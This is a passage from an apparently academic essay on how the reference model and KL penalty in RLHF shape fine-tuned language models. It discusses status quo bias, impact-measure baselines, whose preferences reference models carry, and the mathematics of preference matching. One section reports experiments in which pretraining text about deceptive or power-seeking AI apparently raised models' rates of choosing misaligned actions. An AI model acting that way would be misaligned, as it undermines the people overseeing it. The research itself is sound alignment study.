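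Bargaining also has a serious drawback, because an unfair reference makes the disagreement point unfair too. If the reference always produced x, for example, the majority would already have a utility of 1 and could veto any move to z.

Other methods protect groups without giving the reference this role. *Projection Optimization* (2025) gives each group its own target region for several kinds of reward and looks for a policy close to all of them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) learns a policy such that no group, on average, substantially prefers any fixed lottery over responses, though individual members of a group can still lose.

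### The case for deference

The oldest argument for deferring to a status quo goes back to Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution. Philopedia's *Status Quo Bias* summarises it as the claim that long-surviving arrangements may contain dispersed knowledge that nobody fully understands. Text plausibly contains some of this knowledge. Recipe writers list the ingredients before the steps, and medical leaflets tell readers when to call a doctor. A model that imitates such text learns these practices without anyone having to state the reasons for them, and an annotator quickly comparing two answers may not notice when one is missing.

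But how much of the reference deserves this credit? Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, examine a similar argument about human traits, that evolution would already have found any improvement. They accept it for a trait only if the trait plays the same role today as in the past, involves the same trade-offs, has had time to reach its best value, and serves human well-being as it once served reproduction. They think the argument may hold for the ratio of heart size to body size but does not hold for intelligence.

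By these standards, which their proponents did not apply to reference models, the layout of a recipe does quite well, but a chatbot's reply to someone in distress does badly. Until recently almost nobody had written as an AI assistant, so there was no long-standing practice to inherit, and pretraining selects for predictable text, whether or not it helped its readers.

A more exact argument comes from robotics. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people have already shaped their surroundings to their liking. A robot enters a room that a person, Alice, has been using and finds a vase intact. It considers many reward functions Alice might have, simulates what she could have done in the past under each, and favours those that make the present room likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an indifferent Alice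 had an even chance of breaking the vase on each of ten walks. The vase would survive all ten with probability 1 in 1,024, so finding it intact is strong evidence that she cares about it. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Nobody needs to be told not to knock it down, because someone has obviously put a lot of effort into building it.

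Shah and colleagues compared their robot with one that penalised any change in the room's features. Neither broke the vase. In a room with a moving toy train, the robot that penalised change broke the train to keep it in the same place. In another room, with apple trees and a basket holding two apples, their robot inferred that Alice wanted apples and picked more, while the other did nothing.

The KL penalty is more like the penalty that broke the train, because it depends only on how common a response was, not on whether anyone wanted it to be common. In Shah and colleagues' argument, the evidence comes from people leaving something alone when they could have changed it. An encyclopedia article revised by hundreds of editors provides this kind of evidence and a page of spam provides very little, but a pretrained model learns to predict both.

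Their method has limits that also apply to text. When the robot had information that Alice's route had never passed near a certain vase, it learned nothing from the vase's survival and broke it. We can likewise learn little from text about what people want in situations that few of them have faced. Shah and colleagues also point out that people value the oxygen in the atmosphere although nobody arranged for it to be there, so people may care about something even if they have made no effort to secure it.

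Predictability is the most practical reason for deference. People learn how a model behaves and build habits and products around it. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) counts transition costs, uncertainty and the effort of deliberating among the reasons that often favour keeping things as they are. He also defends a stronger view, that it can be rational to favour an existing valuable thing over a replacement partly because it already exists. When Coca-Cola replaced its classic formula in 1985 with one that had done much better in blind tests, customers objected to losing the old drink rather than to the taste of the new one.

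These are good reasons to be cautious about changing a model that people already use. They give little support for deferring to the usual reference, because an SFT model is normally an intermediate step that no customer has used.

### The reversal test

Nobody chose the pretrained distribution. It reflects whatever text developers collected, and people write a great deal about things they don't endorse, such as fraud. Contractors did choose the example answers behind the SFT model, but they chose them one at a time, and no one decided that A should be 14 times as common as C.

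Bostrom and Ord propose a test for whether someone prefers a default merely because it is the default. Suppose someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad overall, and that lowering it would be bad too. They should then explain why the present value happens to be better than the values on either side, since very few of the possible values can be. Without an explanation, we should suspect status quo bias.

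Some evidence supports the suspicion. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with much less reliable service. About 60% of the first group preferred their own combination of price and reliability, and only 6% chose the other group's. In the second group, 58% preferred their own combination and 6% chose the first group's.

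In the earlier example, two developers serve the same public with the same preferences, but one developer's SFT model favours A by 14 to 1 and the other's favours C by 14 to 1. If both deferred to the status quo, each would lean towards its own model's favourite. A developer who objects to changing the ratio to either 7 to 1 or 28 to 1 has to explain why 14 to 1 is better than both.

Bostrom and Ord discuss four possible replies in the case of intelligence, and three have clear counterparts here. The argument from adaptation corresponds to the Burkean case, the argument from transition costs to the effort of retraining and the disruption to users, and the argument from risk to the conservative argument about wrong rewards. The fourth, that we owe benefits only to people who will exist anyway, is hard to apply to a choice between models. A developer can use any of the first three, but the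 argument from adaptation needs evidence about the particular behaviour, and the arguments from transition costs and risk would apply equally to a reference chosen last week.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a double version of the test, which accounts for transition costs and risk. In an adaptation, a faulty batch of examples is about to cut C's probability in the next SFT model from 5% to 1%, and developers add good examples that bring it back to 5%. Later they find and remove the faulty batch, and C's probability rises to about 21%. If they wouldn't now delete the good examples to lower it again, they probably had reason to add them even without the faulty batch.

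Not everyone accepts the test. Clarke (2016) argues that it needs modification, applies in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think, and allows a kind of reply that they missed. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that the inclinations it is meant to correct may have lasting adaptive value. Nebel regards the test as fallible evidence of irrational bias, not as a definition of it. Even on Nebel's reading, the test makes the choice of reference harder to defend than the choice of β. A developer who has tried higher and lower values of β and found that both worsen results can cite those results in defense, but few developers have run the same experiment on the reference.

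Treating the reference as neutral can also hide the reference's own bias. *BA-DPO* (2026) removes annotators' shared bias towards an attribute, such as a preference for women's names, but measures that bias relative to the reference. In one experiment, the reference signed with a woman-coded name 46.5% of the time and the debiased policy did so 49% of the time, both close to even. But the paper acknowledges that the method keeps any bias already in the reference, so if the reference were at 10%, the method would aim for roughly 10% and count that as unbiased.

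### Which baseline?

An impact measure penalizes an agent's side effects by comparing the agent's results with a baseline state of the world. Researchers have argued for years about which default to use as that baseline. Their work concerns robots and simulated agents, so the parallels with reference models drawn here extend it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show that each simple baseline creates a bad incentive. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent tries to prevent changes it didn't cause. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent takes the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it. A frozen reference model has a related fault. If developers froze it before a new president was elected, it still favours the old president's name, and the reward for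 giving the correct new name must outweigh the penalty for departing from the reference.

Another candidate is inaction, where the agent compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to break because it would have broken anyway. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that an agent with a large past effect has an incentive to reverse it, even if doing so causes harm. Something similar could happen if developers resumed training a long-deployed model with a penalty for diverging from its original SFT version. The penalty would pull the model away from behaviour that users had come to rely on.

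Doing nothing isn't always safe either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where inaction probably means a crash. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent is silence or a refusal, which could be disastrous for someone describing the symptoms of a stroke. If inaction instead means that the developer does no preference fine-tuning, the baseline is whatever the public would have used instead, which might be last year's model or a competitor's but is seldom the SFT model.

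Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step. This removes the incentive to put the vase back. But past damage then becomes part of the baseline, so Krakovna and colleagues have to add simulations of each action's delayed effects. Using the previous policy as the reference is similar. As the repeated tilts showed, the original default then gradually loses influence.

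As an alternative baseline, Lindner and colleagues suggest a policy that experts know to be safe, though they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. They also suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes under the agent's actions and under the baseline, instead of comparing two particular histories. A KL penalty already compares distributions over responses in a similar way, but experts usually don't know that its baseline is safe.

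Even if we trust the baseline, we still have to decide which departures from it should count as bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen, and adjusting the size of the penalty doesn't help. KL divergence has the same problem, since a nat of divergence that corrects a common misconception counts exactly as much as a nat that introduces one.

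## Whose preferences does the reference model carry?

Deferring to a reference model means deferring in part to the people whose choices produced it. Most of them wrote the text it was trained on, such as articles, manuals and forum posts, for their own readers and without an assistant in mind.

Developers then decide which of this text to keep and how often to repeat it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For one of them, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents, so the model trained on some authors' text more than once.

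Developers can also have new text written for training. Tice and colleagues used language models from several companies to generate about 15 million documents in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. Such documents made up about 1% of the training text for two of the models they trained.

People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning have a more direct influence, and they often work under close direction. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, quotes the InstructGPT researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences". The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, scored applicants' sample answers and settled hard cases in a shared chat room.

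Other developers rely on answers that a chatbot wrote. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examines two popular datasets of this kind. In WildChat, real users wrote the prompts and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the replies. Alpaca began with 175 human-written examples, which another OpenAI model expanded to about 52,000. Of the WildChat conversations retrieved on contested topics, 72% took no side, and 62% of a sample of these were refusals rather than balanced answers. In Alpaca, 67% of the examples on such topics took the supportive side. A developer who fine-tunes on either dataset therefore trains the new model on tendencies that OpenAI's models already had.

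Some influences are accidental. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that 13% of the training examples for Tülu 2, a chat model meant for English, were in other languages. Most of these came from conversations that chatbot users had shared online. Tülu got better at answering questions in most of the languages tested but worse in Bengali, which accounted for only 71 of the roughly 1.3 million examples.

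### Said often, approved of, or easy to predict

The reference model can assign a response a high probability because people say it often, because they approve of it, or because its wording is easy to predict, but only approval is a preference.

When some people write more than others, the share of posts expressing a view can differ from the share of people who hold it. Suppose 900 people support a policy and write one post each, while 100 oppose it and write 50 each. Although 90% of these people support the policy, a model that exactly matches the distribution of posts gives opposition a probability of about 85%.

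They may also differ when people write about things they fear. Much writing about AI describes systems that deceive people or seek power, and Tice and colleagues suspected that such text makes models more likely to behave that way. They tested this with questions that offer one aligned and one misaligned action. On questions based on articles, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on filtered text.

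This fits their suspicion but doesn't establish it. Guessing would give 50%, so the first model showed no clear leaning, and the filter had also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI. Adding the documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate only to 51% and had no effect on a second set of questions, based on textbooks. Adding the documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, lowering the two rates to 9% and 6%. The text developers commissioned changed the model's choices more than removing most of the public's writing about AI did.

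Predictability depends on wording. Suppose 30% of writers hold one view and all express it with the same slogan, while 70% hold the opposite view and express it in 100 equally common wordings. The slogan then has a probability of 30%, and each wording of the majority view has a probability of 0.7%. A model that samples from this distribution still expresses the majority view 70% of the time. But a policy that always produces the slogan is 1.2 nats from the reference, while one that always produces a particular wording of the majority view is 5.0 nats away.

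### Opinion surveys

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure whose views models express. It took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of the US public and compared the answers of 60 demographic groups with the probabilities nine models gave each option. A similarity score of 1 means the two distributions match, and 0 means they lie at opposite ends of the scale. The table shows two OpenAI base models (the small ada and the much larger davinci) and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained on human feedback.

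| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The base models' answers were closest to those of people who were politically moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. Text-davinci-003's answers were closer to those of liberals and high earners. Santurkar and colleagues note that this matches the contractors OpenAI reported hiring for InstructGPT, who were mostly young and college-educated.

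However, text-davinci-003 scored lower than davinci for every group in the table, including liberals. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas people within any group disagree, so much of the change was a loss of variety in its answers. AI21 Labs' fine-tuned model stayed close to its base models, which shows that training on feedback does not inevitably cause the shift.

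A base model can score high for a group without having absorbed that group's views. The smallest base model, ada, scored highest for every group in the table. A model that spread its probability almost evenly over the options would look most like whichever group was most divided.

Ryan and colleagues made a similar comparison across seven countries, using 245 survey questions. Meta's Llama 2 base model was closer to Nigerian answers than to American ones by 2.5 percentage points, while the chat version was closer to the American answers by 3.5 points. The chat version also favored American over Jordanian answers by 4.5 points, up from 0.3 in the base model, but the comparisons with Germany and Australia hardly changed. Meta did not release the intermediate SFT model, so nobody outside the company can tell which training stage caused the shift.

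For English dialects, it is clearer which training stage introduces the bias. Ryan and colleagues gave models transcripts of a word-guessing game played by American, Indian and Nigerian speakers and asked for the secret word. Base models did about equally badly on all three dialects. After fine-tuning, the gap between dialects reached as much as 17.1 points, and most of it appeared during supervised fine-tuning. In one case that stage raised accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. An alignment stage created this disparity, whereas *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* attributes the reference model's bias to its not yet being aligned. Since the reference is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, the KL penalty would tend to preserve the disparity.

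### Penalty or shared weights?

None of these comparisons shows how a leaning gets from the reference to the final policy. One route is the KL penalty, and the other is the policy's starting weights, which would carry the leaning even with no penalty. Because the same model usually serves as both the reference and the starting point, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, most experiments can't separate the two routes.

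Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same supervised fine-tuning and then the same DPO training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen documents about well-behaved AI. Supervised fine-tuning has no reference model, so the weights must have carried this difference through that stage. During DPO, either the weights or the reference model could have preserved it.

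Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, estimated how models weighed honesty against kindness by asking them what a speaker would say to someone who had, for example, baked a bad cake. They trained eight models, one for each combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The choice of starting model appeared to matter more than the dataset or the method, but each starting model also determined the reference model.

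Ryan and colleagues report a case where shared weights are a more likely explanation than the KL penalty. They took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and ranked countries by how predictable each one was as an answer under each model. The ranking from the chat model Starling was close to its base model's and quite different from its reward model's. Developers compute the KL penalty only on training prompts, and few of those were probably about topics such as flags. The measure captures predictability more directly than approval, since a sentence can be predictable because people often mention the country it names.

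The clearest evidence that models inherit preferences through shared weights comes from reward models, which developers usually start from a language model and train without a KL penalty. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying pretrained models differed in the same way.

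Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With a larger dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close most of that gap, but a gap remained between each of these models and Alibaba's Qwen.

A base model's leanings can therefore enter the objective twice, through π_ref and through the reward, as in the earlier example of a reward model that slightly favours likely responses. It is also hard to say whose preference the gap reflects. Both companies train largely on public text, so the gap may come more from how each company selects and weights that text than from any population's view of freedom and love.

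Bhatia and colleagues come closest to isolating the penalty. Throughout training, they asked models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training a small Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 points, and that share had essentially peaked after 9% of the training.

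Preference training on standard datasets usually changed the answers less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this stability to the data, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took the same stance. The KL penalty is not the main reason. On climate change, PPO with the penalty raised support by 20 points, and SimPO, which uses no reference model, raised it by 27. Bhatia and colleagues call the overall drift minimal, which understates the change on this topic.

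Bhatia and colleagues therefore built 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides. On immigration, PPO still left the WildChat-trained model almost unchanged, whichever side the data favoured. DPO raised support by 53 points when the data favoured support, and raised opposition by 46 points when the data favoured opposition. The model's stances moved further when the researchers weakened PPO's KL penalty, which is direct evidence that the penalty can keep a model's stances close to those of its reference.

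The reference model does not always prevent large shifts in preferences. In Llama and Qwen models trained on Alpaca, PPO raised opposition to immigration by 37 points. (The paper prints identical changes for the two models on every topic, so at least one set is probably a mistake.) SimPO, which uses no reference model, raised support by only 15 points in the WildChat-trained model when the data favoured support. The method and the starting weights can matter as much as the penalty.

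### Extending the designers' judgement

Even where the reference does shape the final policy, its influence needs a justification. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider, supplying independent evidence, and having authority to decide because they represent a wider population. We can ask whether any of these roles fits the people behind the reference.

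Contractors who write example answers can extend the developer's judgement, as InstructGPT's contractors did. So can people who filter text or commission documents on the developer's instructions. Selecting web text shapes the reference model, but the people who wrote that text don't extend the developer's judgement, because they never tried to answer as the developer would.

This role gives the reference little independent weight. In Coyne's account, designers who disagree with an annotator acting on their behalf have no reason to keep the annotator's answer. If the later comparisons are also meant to extend the designers' judgement, then the comparisons and the reference are two estimates of what the same people want, and the better one should take precedence when they conflict. The comparisons may often be the better estimate, since recognising a good answer is usually easier than writing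 one.

If the comparisons come from the public instead, the penalty lets the designers restrain the public's choices. Coyne thinks companies have a fair claim to decide matters of style, because the product and its reputation are theirs. That claim is much weaker for political questions. It is weaker still for a developer who fine-tunes on WildChat, since the resulting reference model carries OpenAI's judgement rather than the developer's.

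### Supplying evidence

Training text contains both kinds of evidence that Coyne distinguishes, evidence about facts and evidence about a community's standards. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles, already relies on the second kind. Coyne points out that when the model judges whether an answer is "harmful", it uses what it learned from pretraining text about how people understand the word.

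For conventions like this, how often people write something is very good evidence of whether they approve of it, because common usage largely determines what a word means and what a normal letter of condolence looks like.

The best argument for treating the reference as evidence on other questions is that so many people wrote the text it was trained on. Condorcet's jury theorem holds that if judges decide independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. InstructGPT used 40 contractors, while a pretraining corpus may have millions of authors.

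But authors copy one another. If the correlation between any two of n opinions is ρ, their average is only as precise as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent opinions. With ρ = 0.01, a million authors are worth about 100 independent judges, and 40 annotators are worth about 29. The authors' advantage shrinks from 25,000 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1. It would be larger if the annotators' shared instructions made their answers more alike.

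Collecting more posts doesn't correct for who writes them, either. In the example of the 900 supporters and 100 opponents, ten times as many posts from the same mix of people would still leave the model at 85% opposition.

Annotator pools have the same problem, often more severely. OpenAI's contractors included almost nobody over 65, whereas the web has many older authors, so a reference model could preserve views that the annotators would never supply. The survey results only partly support this. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models matched the views of lower-income and Christian respondents more closely than OpenAI's fine-tuned models did. But every model, including the base models, poorly represented people over 65, widowed people and frequent worshippers.

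If the penalty is supposed to preserve evidence from the wider public, the SFT model usually used as the reference is the wrong choice, because it already imitates a small group of contractors or another company's chatbot. A pretrained model is a more natural reference, although it also predicts spam and abuse.

### Holding authority

People with authority give others a reason to act because of who they are, whether or not they are right. Coyne argues that annotators could have this authority as a kind of "mini-legislature", but they must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the designers must agree to be bound by the annotators' decisions.

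The people who wrote the training text meet neither condition. Nobody sampled them, prolific writers count many times over, and many people have never published anything. They didn't know they were helping to decide how an assistant should answer, so they neither agreed to it nor discussed it with one another. Developers haven't agreed to be bound by them and routinely remove text they don't want. Coyne considers authority incompatible with extending the designers' judgement, because designers who select and overrule people to suit themselves destroy the independence that authority requires. Developers destroy writers' independence in the same way when they filter training text.

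A defender of the reference model can reply that the annotators fail these conditions too. OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. The few dozen people chosen this way have no public mandate, and the far larger group of people who wrote the training text at least includes some whom the screening would exclude. The defender can therefore question why the annotators should be allowed to overturn what the larger group wrote.

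This is a good argument against claiming a mandate for the annotators, but it doesn't give one to the people who wrote the pretraining text. The annotators also have the advantage of having answered the relevant question. When they marked one response as better, they expressed a view about how an assistant should respond. However many people posted the same thing on a forum ten years ago, they weren't addressing that question.

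A developer who presented a model's default political stance as the public's would therefore be guilty of what Coyne calls misattribution. The developer would appear to share responsibility for that stance with millions of people while still deciding which of them counted.

Coyne recommends that annotators' role depend on the question. They should provide evidence about medication doses and offensive language, mainly apply the designers' judgement on tone, and exercise representative authority over political controversies. By that standard, the people behind the reference model can contribute on doses, offensiveness and tone, but have no standing to settle political controversies. The KL penalty, however, applies in the same way to all these questions, so answers that are equally rare under the reference model need the same lead in reward whether they concern doses, tone or politics.

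## How much does the reference count against what people prefer?

Suppose the reward has no errors for the KL penalty to guard against, but people disagree about which response is best. We can then calculate how much weight the penalty gives to the reference model and how much to people's preferences.

### The reference's share of the weight

Let group i make up a share w_i of the public, with the shares adding up to 1. Let p_i(y) be the probability with which the group would like the model to give response y. If each group's reward is ln p_i(y), the average reward is r(y) = Σ_i w_i·ln p_i(y), and the tilted policy becomes

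π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·Π_i p_i(y)^(w_i/β).

The reference has an exponent of 1, and the groups' exponents add up to 1/β. Dividing every exponent by the total, 1 + 1/β, gives a weighted geometric average inside the brackets:

π\*(y) ∝ [π_ref(y)^(β/(1+β)) · Π_i p_i(y)^(w_i/(1+β))]^(1+1/β).

The reference's share of the total weight is therefore β/(1+β), which is half at β = 1, 9% at β = 0.1 and 1% at β = 0.01. The outer power then makes the likelier responses even more likely. At β = 0.1 this power is 11, which turns an average of 55 to 45 into 90 to 10.

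Statisticians call a weighted geometric average of distributions a logarithmic opinion pool. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, describe the optimum of RLHF in these terms, with a weight of 1 on the reference and 1/β on the distribution that the reward implies. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that such a pool minimises the weighted sum of the divergences KL(π‖p_i). We can use this to find where the sharpening comes from. With H(π) for the policy's entropy, the fine-tuning objective is

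J(π) = −Σ_i w_i·KL(π‖p_i) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − H(π).

The first two terms are what a pool minimises, with the reference as an extra member of weight β. The last term penalises variety, and an entropy bonus of strength 1 would cancel it and leave the plain geometric average.

These percentages depend on the scale of the rewards. If a developer multiplies every reward by c, the reference's share becomes β/(β + c). At β = 1, a fivefold rescaling therefore cuts the share from 50% to 17%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Log-probabilities are on the Bradley–Terry scale if a group's members choose y₁ over y₂ with odds of p_i(y₁) to p_i(y₂).

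Scale also affects the balance between groups. Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, gives an example with three models that learn from one another. One has a quarter of the influence and favours a response by 6 units of reward. The other two share the remaining influence and favour a rival response by 1 unit each. If training adds up rewards weighted by influence, the first response wins by 1.5 to 0.75. If training uses only the probability of winning a comparison, which can't exceed 1, the rival wins.

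Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's votes, which yields the logarithm of the pooled vote share rather than the average of the groups' log-probabilities. Suppose 60% of people choose y₁ 60% of the time, and the other 40% choose it only 1% of the time. Pooling the votes gives y₁ 36%, while averaging the log-probabilities gives it 17%. The examples below use pooled votes.

### Why a 9% weight can still decide the outcome

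In an arithmetic average, a member with 9% of the weight can move the result by at most nine percentage points. A geometric average has no such limit. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) pools one forecast of 0.1% and one of 50% with equal weights. The arithmetic average is 25%, but the logarithmic pool (the normalized geometric average) is about 3% because the extreme forecast dominates.

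A reference model can be far more extreme than that. If it gives y₁ a probability of one in a million and y₂ the rest, and 60% of people prefer y₁, then at β = 0.1 the optimal policy produces y₁ about 0.006% of the time. An arithmetic average with the same 9% weight on the reference would produce it about 55% of the time. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* also proves that the other direction of the divergence, KL(p_i‖π), leads to the arithmetic average.

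As with any tie in reward, an evenly split public leaves the whole decision to the reference.

Vojnović gives an example in which a frozen checkpoint prevails despite having little weight. In each round of training, a model's anchor is a geometric mix of 20% the checkpoint and 80% the model's own current policy. Over many rounds, the trained model's own preference comes to count five times as much as the checkpoint's. But the checkpoint favours its response by a factor of e⁶, or about 400, while the trained model's mild preference for another response, counted five times, amounts to a factor of e⁵, or about 150. The trained model therefore gives the checkpoint's favourite 71% of the time and its own favourite 26%.

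### A public that splits 60 to 40

Suppose 60% of people prefer y₁ to y₂. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and the optimal policy's odds of y₁ to y₂ are the reference's odds times 1.5^(1/β). The table shows how often this policy produces y₁ under three reference models.

| Penalty strength | Reference 10/90 | Reference 50/50 | Reference 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β → ∞ | 10% | 50% | 90% |
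| β = 1 | 14% | 60% | 93% |
| β = 0.5 | 20% | 69% | 95% |
| β = 0.156 | 60% | 93% | 99% |
| β = 0.1 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| β → 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the 10/90 reference, only β ≈ 0.156 reproduces the public's 60/40 split. A stronger penalty under-represents the majority, and a weaker one under-represents the minority. With the 90/10 reference, no positive β gives 60%, because the policy starts at 90% and a reward that favours y₁ can only raise that share.

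If v is the public's odds in favour of the majority's choice and o the reference's, the value of β that matches them is

β = ln v/(ln v − ln o).

The matching β is positive only if the reference gives the majority's choice less probability than the public does. If the reference already matches the public's 60/40 split, no finite β preserves that split. Training on accurate preferences then makes the model less representative, raising the probability of the majority's choice to 69% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1.

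A developer uses the same β for every prompt, so the policy can't match the public's split on all of them. Setting β separately for each prompt would require knowing that split in advance, and would still fail in the last column. Sometimes no single β works even for one prompt. In the A/B/C example, the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 correspond to preferred proportions of 9%, 24% and 67%. Matching the ratio of A to B takes β = 0.49, A to C takes 0.43, and B to C takes 0.38.

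Commonly used values of β fall near the bottom of the table. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives a range of 0.01 to 0.1 and attributes the near-total dominance of majorities at such values to the KL term. That seems to me only half right, since without the term the majority would win every time. The problem is that β controls both the pull towards the reference and the variety of the output, so a developer who lowers it to weaken the pull also loses variety.

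### Preference matching

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao et al., first released in 2024 and since revised) turns the public's proportions into a formal target. A policy is preference matching if π(y) = exp(r(y))/Σ exp(r(y′)), where the sum runs over all responses. Xiao and colleagues prove that training with the standard penalty generally misses this target. The trained policy matches preferences for every possible reward only if β = 1 and the reference is uniform, and no real language model is uniform over texts. A different β can still match by chance on a particular prompt, as 0.156 does above.

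To find a penalty that always works, they replace the KL term with an unknown function R of the policy's own probability and maximise Σ π(y)·[r(y) + R(π(y))]. At the maximum, r(y) plus the derivative of π·R(π) must be the same for every response. Preference matching requires r(y) = ln π(y) + constant. The derivative must therefore equal −ln π plus a constant, and integrating gives

R(π) = −ln π + a + b/π.

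The terms with a and b add the same amount to the objective for every policy, so they don't change which policy is best. That leaves an entropy bonus with a strength of exactly 1 and no reference model.

Other f-divergences don't remove the bias. The resulting policy doesn't match the target even when the reference is uniform and β = 1, because the reference's probability is no longer multiplied by an exponential function of the reward.

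Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which a minority's preferences have virtually no effect on the trained model. Penn DBEI, the University of Pennsylvania's biostatistics department, summarises the problem as training that favours majority opinions. Under the formula, however, either the majority's or the minority's preference can nearly disappear. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference gives that response a probability of 1%, the policy produces it only 1.5% of the time at β = 1, so the majority's preference nearly disappears. At β = 0.1, the policy produces it 37% of the time. If the reference instead gives it a probability of 99%, the policy produces it 99.98% of the time at β = 0.1, and the minority's preference nearly disappears. This differs from the distribution collapse discussed earlier, which happens as β goes to zero even if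 people don't disagree.

### Why response length matters

Splits of 99 to 1 are common between two whole responses, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so falls exponentially with length. If a typical token has a probability of 0.8, a 50-token response has a probability of about one in 70,000 and a 100-token response about one in 5 billion. The reference then gives the shorter response 70,000 times the probability of the longer one, however good the longer one is. To become equally probable after fine-tuning, the longer response needs a reward lead of 11.2 at β = 1, but only 1.1 at β = 0.1, which corresponds to winning 75% of comparisons. Xiao and colleagues think length may explain the lopsided reference probabilities in their experiments.

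The bias may again be much milder between kinds of answer than between two particular texts. There are vastly more 100-token texts than 50-token ones, so a reference can easily give long answers half the time.

### Keeping the text readable

Training with the entropy bonus alone went badly. On OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) rose to about 2,340, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. A Llama-2-7B model answered one prompt by repeating the word "thank". Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the entropy bonus, which rewards variety, spreads probability over them unless the reward model scores them all very low.

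Xiao and colleagues therefore made the method conditional. If a response's probability under the reference model meets a threshold, the entropy bonus applies, and the reference has no further effect on that response's odds against others that meet the threshold. Below the threshold, the usual penalty for diverging from the reference applies.

The reference model still determines which text counts as meaningful. The tested thresholds were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and hardly any whole paragraph has a probability that high, so in practice the rule makes sense only if it applies to single tokens. A response is then free of the reference model's influence only if every one of its tokens clears the threshold. At 0.3, at most three candidates for the next token can do so at any point in the text. An unusual but clear sentence therefore fails the test along with gibberish, and people with uncommon views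 may well need such sentences to express them.

They then measured how closely each trained model followed the reward model. For each test prompt, they generated two responses, computed the trained model's relative probability of each, and took the KL divergence from the reward model's preference between them, where zero means a perfect match.

| Model and penalty strength | KL penalty | Conditional method, best threshold |
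|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

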